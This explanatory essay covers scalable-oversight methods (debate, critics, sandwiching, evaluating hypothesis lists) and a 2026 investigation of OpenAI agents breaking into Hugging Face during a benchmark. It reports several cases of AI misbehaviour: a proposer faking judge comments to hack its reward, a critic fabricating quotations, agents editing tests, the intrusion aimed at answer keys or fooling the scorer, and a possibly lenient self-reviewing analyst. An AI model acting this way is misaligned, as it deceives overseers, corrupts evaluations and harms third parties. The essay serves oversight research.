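Recchia and colleagues note a similar pattern in the open debates of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Overall, open debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy, but judges did better with it when the model preferred the wrong answer and worse when it preferred the right one. An opposing argument may make judges trust the model less, whether or not it is right. This helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, or if judges can check an answer they doubt.

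Checking also carries risks. In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 itself. They got 73 per cent of answers right, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. An assistant that helps an overseer test its own leading explanation may suggest the wrong things to check, which is another reason to get objections from an independent critic.

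### Experts who may change their minds

Debaters must defend their answer even if their opponent has convinced them that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. This continues for up to five turns, and then a weaker model gives its verdict.

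The judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, 57.0 per cent when it saw the two models' separate arguments, 49.2 per cent with debate, and 19.6 per cent when working alone. The test used 620 difficult questions, and the researchers kept only those on which exactly one of the two models was right, so these figures, too, concern choosing between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

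The judge had little effect on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and in a check, GPT-4o-mini as judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer. Always accepting the original answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than the whole procedure was.

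In more than a third of cases, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. The initial disagreement was more useful to an overseer than the agreed answer, because it put the right answer next to a rival. Anyone who uses this method should keep the models' original answers and treat the agreed answer as one more opinion. It is still worth looking for the point that the difference between two answers depends on, because it often suggests a check that could distinguish between them.

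### Training models to debate

The experiments so far used models not specially trained for debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and results from such training have begun to appear. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

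Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, though the peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. Training with the known right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the right answers.

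The critic also learned to win, sometimes dishonestly. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but agreeing with the proposer reduced its reward. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations from the proposer's solution. Without a length limit, it wrote more and more and won almost every debate, so the researchers restricted it to 50 to 150 words.

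Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with a smaller model and easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer became more accurate in that study too, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to the smaller model having little left to learn about the problems.

All of this training rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the critic had named a true alternative. An overseer who asked such a critic for rival explanations should expect padding, including rivals supported by invented evidence. It might be better to reward the critic for a rival hypothesis only if a later check supported it, but these experiments did not test that.

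### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle questions far too large for a judge to work through. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,024. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range and points to a half where the count is wrong. If the original claim was false, the opponent can always find such a half. They keep halving the range this way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without counting the primes.

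Perfect play requires unlimited computing power, so real debaters may be unable to find the error in an argument. A dishonest debater can split a claim into so many steps that neither side can locate the false one, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers the newest answer, in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims. The opponent then either picks one of them to examine or wins outright by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

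For example, suppose a claim is true if most research papers on a subject support it, and a debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks one paper at random from the supposed two-thirds has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding a misrepresented one. But if the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misrepresented paper could change the outcome, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules do not let the debater rely on such a fragile argument.

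If the smaller claims need splitting again, the probabilities at each level are multiplied together. After three levels, a single attempt has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim. About 300 attempts would give a 99 per cent chance of finding one, whereas checking 99 items at each of three levels would take nearly a million judgements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question. They assume that the question splits in this stable way and that human judgement on the smallest claims can serve as the standard of truth. A judge with a confirmation bias about those claims would weaken the guarantee.

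These guarantees apply to yes-or-no questions, where the true answer is always one of the two being debated. If a debate shows that the agent did not fix the bug, the overseer still does not know whether it edited the test, special-cased the code or did something nobody has suggested.

In the holiday example, the debaters also propose the destinations themselves. If the judge can correctly rank any two places, a debater who names anything but the best one will lose to an opponent who names it. Nobody has to supply the right answer in advance, but the debaters must be able to find it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds a formal model of this kind of debate and measures a debate's error by how far the winning answer is from the truth. In practice, the two debaters are usually copies of one AI model, so neither will propose a hypothesis that the model never generates.

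An overseer could instead have AI systems debate each hypothesis on a list as a separate yes-or-no question. If every hypothesis failed and the judge's verdicts were sound, the overseer would know that the list lacked the true explanation and would have to look for it elsewhere.

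## Testing an assistant before an overseer relies on it

Before depending on an assistant's lists in a real incident, an overseer should find out how often they omit the true explanation. None of the experiments described so far both counted the distinct hypotheses on a list and measured how the list changed a person's decisions. A test can do both by combining the earlier steps.

### The test, step by step

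1. **Collect past cases with a known outcome.** For coding agents, these could be incidents whose cause engineers later confirmed. Keep only the evidence that was available when someone had to decide, and leave out any case the assistant could have read about in training.
2. **Have experts write the key.** Two experts see only that evidence and separately list the live hypotheses. They then agree on one list, at one level of detail, with checks that would tell the entries apart. They finish before anyone runs the assistant, so its answers cannot influence the key.
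3. **Run the assistant.** Use the same prompt and tools that the overseer will use.
4. **Merge paraphrases.** Someone who does not know the outcome merges entries that predict the same results on the experts' checks.
5. **Score the lists.** Record coverage of the key, the number of repeats, the share of entries that are padding, and whether the list includes the decisive hypothesis, the one that turned out to be true.
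6. **Measure decisions.** Overseers decide each case, then decide again. A randomly chosen half see the assistant's list in between, and the others get the same extra time without it.

Suppose the experts' answer key lists five possible explanations for a passing test: a real fix, an edited test, special-cased code, an intermittent failure and a test that never ran. The assistant offers six explanations, which cover the first four and include two repeats. Coverage is 80 per cent, but if the test never ran, the assistant has missed the explanation the overseer needed. The evaluation therefore needs to report how often the assistant misses the decisive hypothesis, separately from coverage.

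Experts can miss hypotheses too. If the true cause is not in their key, the evaluator should add it and record that the experts missed it. If an assistant proposes a hypothesis that is not in the key, the experts should judge it without knowing its source and, if it is good, add it to the key for every assistant in the comparison. Otherwise the test would count good hypotheses that the experts missed as padding.

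The test also needs separate counts of the wrong decisions that overseers corrected after seeing the list of hypotheses and the right decisions they abandoned, because a net gain can hide the cases in which the list did harm.

### Sandwiching

The sixth step resembles sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 for studying oversight before AI systems surpass every human expert. The model sits between two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles: non-experts who know what they want but cannot do the task or supervise the model without help, a model that can do the task but may not do what they want, and experts who can reliably evaluate the result. The non-experts supervise the model using some oversight method, and the experts' evaluation shows how close the non-experts came to expert supervision.

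Bowman and colleagues ran the first well-known version of this test in 2022, using known answers to the questions in place of experts' judgment. People who could chat with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. That would make sense if the successful participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model, which is a less encouraging explanation of the original result.

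Such a strategy can score higher than either partner alone without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5. The model gets 70 per cent right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 30 they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the expected score is 30 + 0.7 × 70, or 79. The strategy no longer beats the model alone once the person knows nothing that the model does not. But the reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, since they may have talked longer about harder questions.

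Few participants in Recchia and colleagues' own experiment knew its subjects, which were law, medicine and Lojban. Across both groups, participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent before they talked with the model to 71 per cent afterwards, still below the model's 75 per cent. If experts would have scored 100 per cent, participants closed 36 per cent of the gap between their initial accuracy and the experts' ((71 − 55) ÷ (100 − 55)). They would have closed 44 per cent by copying the model every time. A sandwiching test should therefore include "always accept the assistant's first answer" as a baseline.

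The model's own answer was wrong on one question per participant. People got 72 of these 192 questions right, or 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing between two answers. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different replies, or both. Careful questioning therefore led people to the right answer in about a fifth of the cases in which the model had been wrong. An evaluator has to score those cases separately to see this.

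Later work has moved beyond quiz questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the design to software, with users who cannot fully specify what they want or check what they receive. Elasky and colleagues replaced the non-experts with weaker models in their experiments with critics. The natural version of the design for lists of hypotheses compares non-experts who have the assistant's list with non-experts who do not, and compares both groups with the experts who wrote the answer key.

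### How many cases to use

Suppose an assistant omits the decisive hypothesis from 10 of 100 lists. The estimated miss rate is 10 per cent, but another 100 cases could easily give a different figure. The table shows 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals for tests of three sizes.

| Cases | Lists without the decisive hypothesis | 95 per cent interval for the miss rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.5 to 25.6 |
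| 100 | 10 | 5.5 to 17.4 |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4 to 13.3 |

An assistant with a perfect test score can also miss hypotheses in later cases. If its true miss rate were 3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of missing none in 100 cases, so a perfect score on 100 cases doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 cases without a miss.

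These figures assume that each case is a separate incident. Running the assistant ten times on each of ten incidents gives 100 lists, but mainly shows how it handles those ten incidents. The figures also apply only to the whole mix of cases. If only ten of the 100 cases involve tampering and the assistant misses none of them, its miss rate for tampering could still be as high as 26 per cent. An overseer who worries most about tampering needs to test more tampering cases than would occur naturally, and should report those results separately.

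Comparing assistants requires even larger tests. An evaluator would need about 430 cases for each assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent. Giving both assistants the same cases usually reduces this number, because neither assistant then gets a harder set. Most teams have far fewer confirmed incidents than they would need, so they can expect to identify a bad assistant but not to rank two good ones.

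The evaluator should also count complete lists directly, because average coverage can make lists look more complete than they are. Suppose every case has four live hypotheses and the assistant has a 75 per cent chance of listing each one. If its omissions are independent, about 32 per cent of lists will contain all four (0.75⁴). If they are not, the share of complete lists could range from zero, when every list omits exactly one hypothesis, to 75 per cent, when the assistant lists all four in three-quarters of cases and none in the rest.

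### When the verdict trains the model

An overseer who accepts a wrong answer in ordinary use makes one mistake. If the overseer's verdict is used as a reward in training, accepting a wrong answer also teaches the model to produce more like it. Elasky and colleagues note that this teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds reward.

A calculation shows how much damage one missing hypothesis can do. Suppose a coding agent edits the test in 5 per cent of its attempts and tries an honest fix in the rest, half of which work. The judge assesses honest fixes perfectly but never considers that the agent might have edited the test, so it accepts every attempt that does so. At first, the judge is right 95 per cent of the time. In each round of training, the agent learns to reproduce the mix of attempts that earned a reward. Editing the test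 earns a reward twice as often as trying an honest fix, so the odds of editing double each round. After five rounds, the agent edits the test in 63 per cent of its attempts.

Now suppose an assistant suggests "the agent edited the test" often enough for the judge to catch 60 per cent of the edits. The judge accepts the other 40 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent success rate of honest fixes. In this example, even an imperfect list therefore reverses the direction of training, and editing becomes rarer with each round.

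Wrong rejections matter more here than Elasky and colleagues' remark suggests. If the extra hypotheses made the judge so suspicious that it also rejected half of the working fixes, only 25 per cent of honest attempts would earn a reward. Editing would again be rewarded more often, at 40 per cent, and would spread. Developers who use lists of hypotheses in training should therefore measure wrong acceptances as well as wrong rejections. They should also check that the judge tests the rival hypotheses instead of repeating them, a problem that appeared in the experiments with critics.

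Real training is more complicated, because models change gradually and developers use other safeguards. But the judge's initial accuracy of 95 per cent would be just as poor a guide to what the model was learning.

### An assistant with a reason to omit something

The omissions discussed so far have been ordinary failures of search. An assistant's training or instructions may also give it an incentive to leave a hypothesis out. For example, the true explanation might be a fault in the assistant's own earlier work or misconduct by another copy of the same model. The developer might also have rewarded the assistant for reassuring answers.

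Average accuracy would hardly reveal that an assistant omits explanations that are awkward for it. Suppose the true explanation is awkward for the assistant in 2 per cent of cases, and a candid assistant lists 90 per cent of decisive hypotheses. An assistant that does equally well on ordinary cases but always omits the awkward explanation would list 88.2 per cent (0.98 × 90). A test with 100 cases cannot detect a difference that small.

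Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a related objection to judging oversight methods by accuracy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Because current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would score well, although it involves no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for a false one:

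agent score difference = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest.

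An evaluator can test lists in the same way by telling the assistant to leave out the decisive hypothesis in some cases. Suppose overseers decide correctly 80 per cent of the time with candid lists, 60 per cent with no list and 45 per cent with doctored lists. Overseers then benefit from candid lists but do worse with doctored lists than they would alone. Such a test assumes that a model told to mislead behaves much like one that misleads without being told to, an assumption Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark.

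A second test, which needs no such instruction, uses pairs of cases with identical evidence, except that the agent under review is a copy of the assistant in one and comes from a different company in the other. The assistant might list tampering as a hypothesis for both agents in most pairs, only for the other company's agent in nine, and only for its own copy in none. If it treated the two agents alike, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 tests. The test can detect a reason for omitting a hypothesis only if the evaluator has thought of that reason. It may also fail if the assistant recognises the test and behaves differently.

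### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A real investigation in 2026 involved both rival hypotheses and a possibly biased assistant. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark. They might have done so to steal the answer keys, or to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers would address the first motive but do little about the second.

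The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's initial statement that the agents broke in to steal solutions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets the agents accessed were stored solutions to challenges from the benchmark and a related one. This doesn't settle why they broke in, because they also hoped that material from other attempts would show how the scorer worked, and either motive would lead them to the same target.

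METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to investigate with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The table compares the main evidence with what each account predicts.

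| Evidence | If the agents wanted answer keys | If they wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| They accessed stored solutions | Expected | Expected |
| They could already work out the final answer to any task | Surprising | Expected |
| Many believed that their task had no legitimate solution | Surprising | Expected |
| They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer | Favours neither account | Expected |

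The agents were wrong about the last point. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the agents' belief that it did explains why having the answers was not enough for them.

The investigators also had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Information about the scorer, or access to it, was a motive for 97 agents, and solutions or records of other attempts were a motive for 89. At least 86 agents therefore had both motives, so the two accounts were not mutually exclusive. When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

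Wijk and colleagues concluded that understanding the scorer was the primary motive. The evidence favors that explanation, but the percentages are uncertain. The investigators had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If 16 of the 60 agents really wanted solutions and the AI wrongly classified them as wanting to understand the scorer, then wanting solutions would be the more common motive.

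The AI analyst the investigators relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had a possible reason to be lenient, since copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one example, from a footnote quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

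Having people and another company's model classify a random sample of the same 100 agents would have tested for this bias. A stronger check on motive would be to repeat the benchmark and tell the agents exactly how the scorer works. If they had mainly wanted that information, far fewer should try to break in. The investigators could not run this experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.
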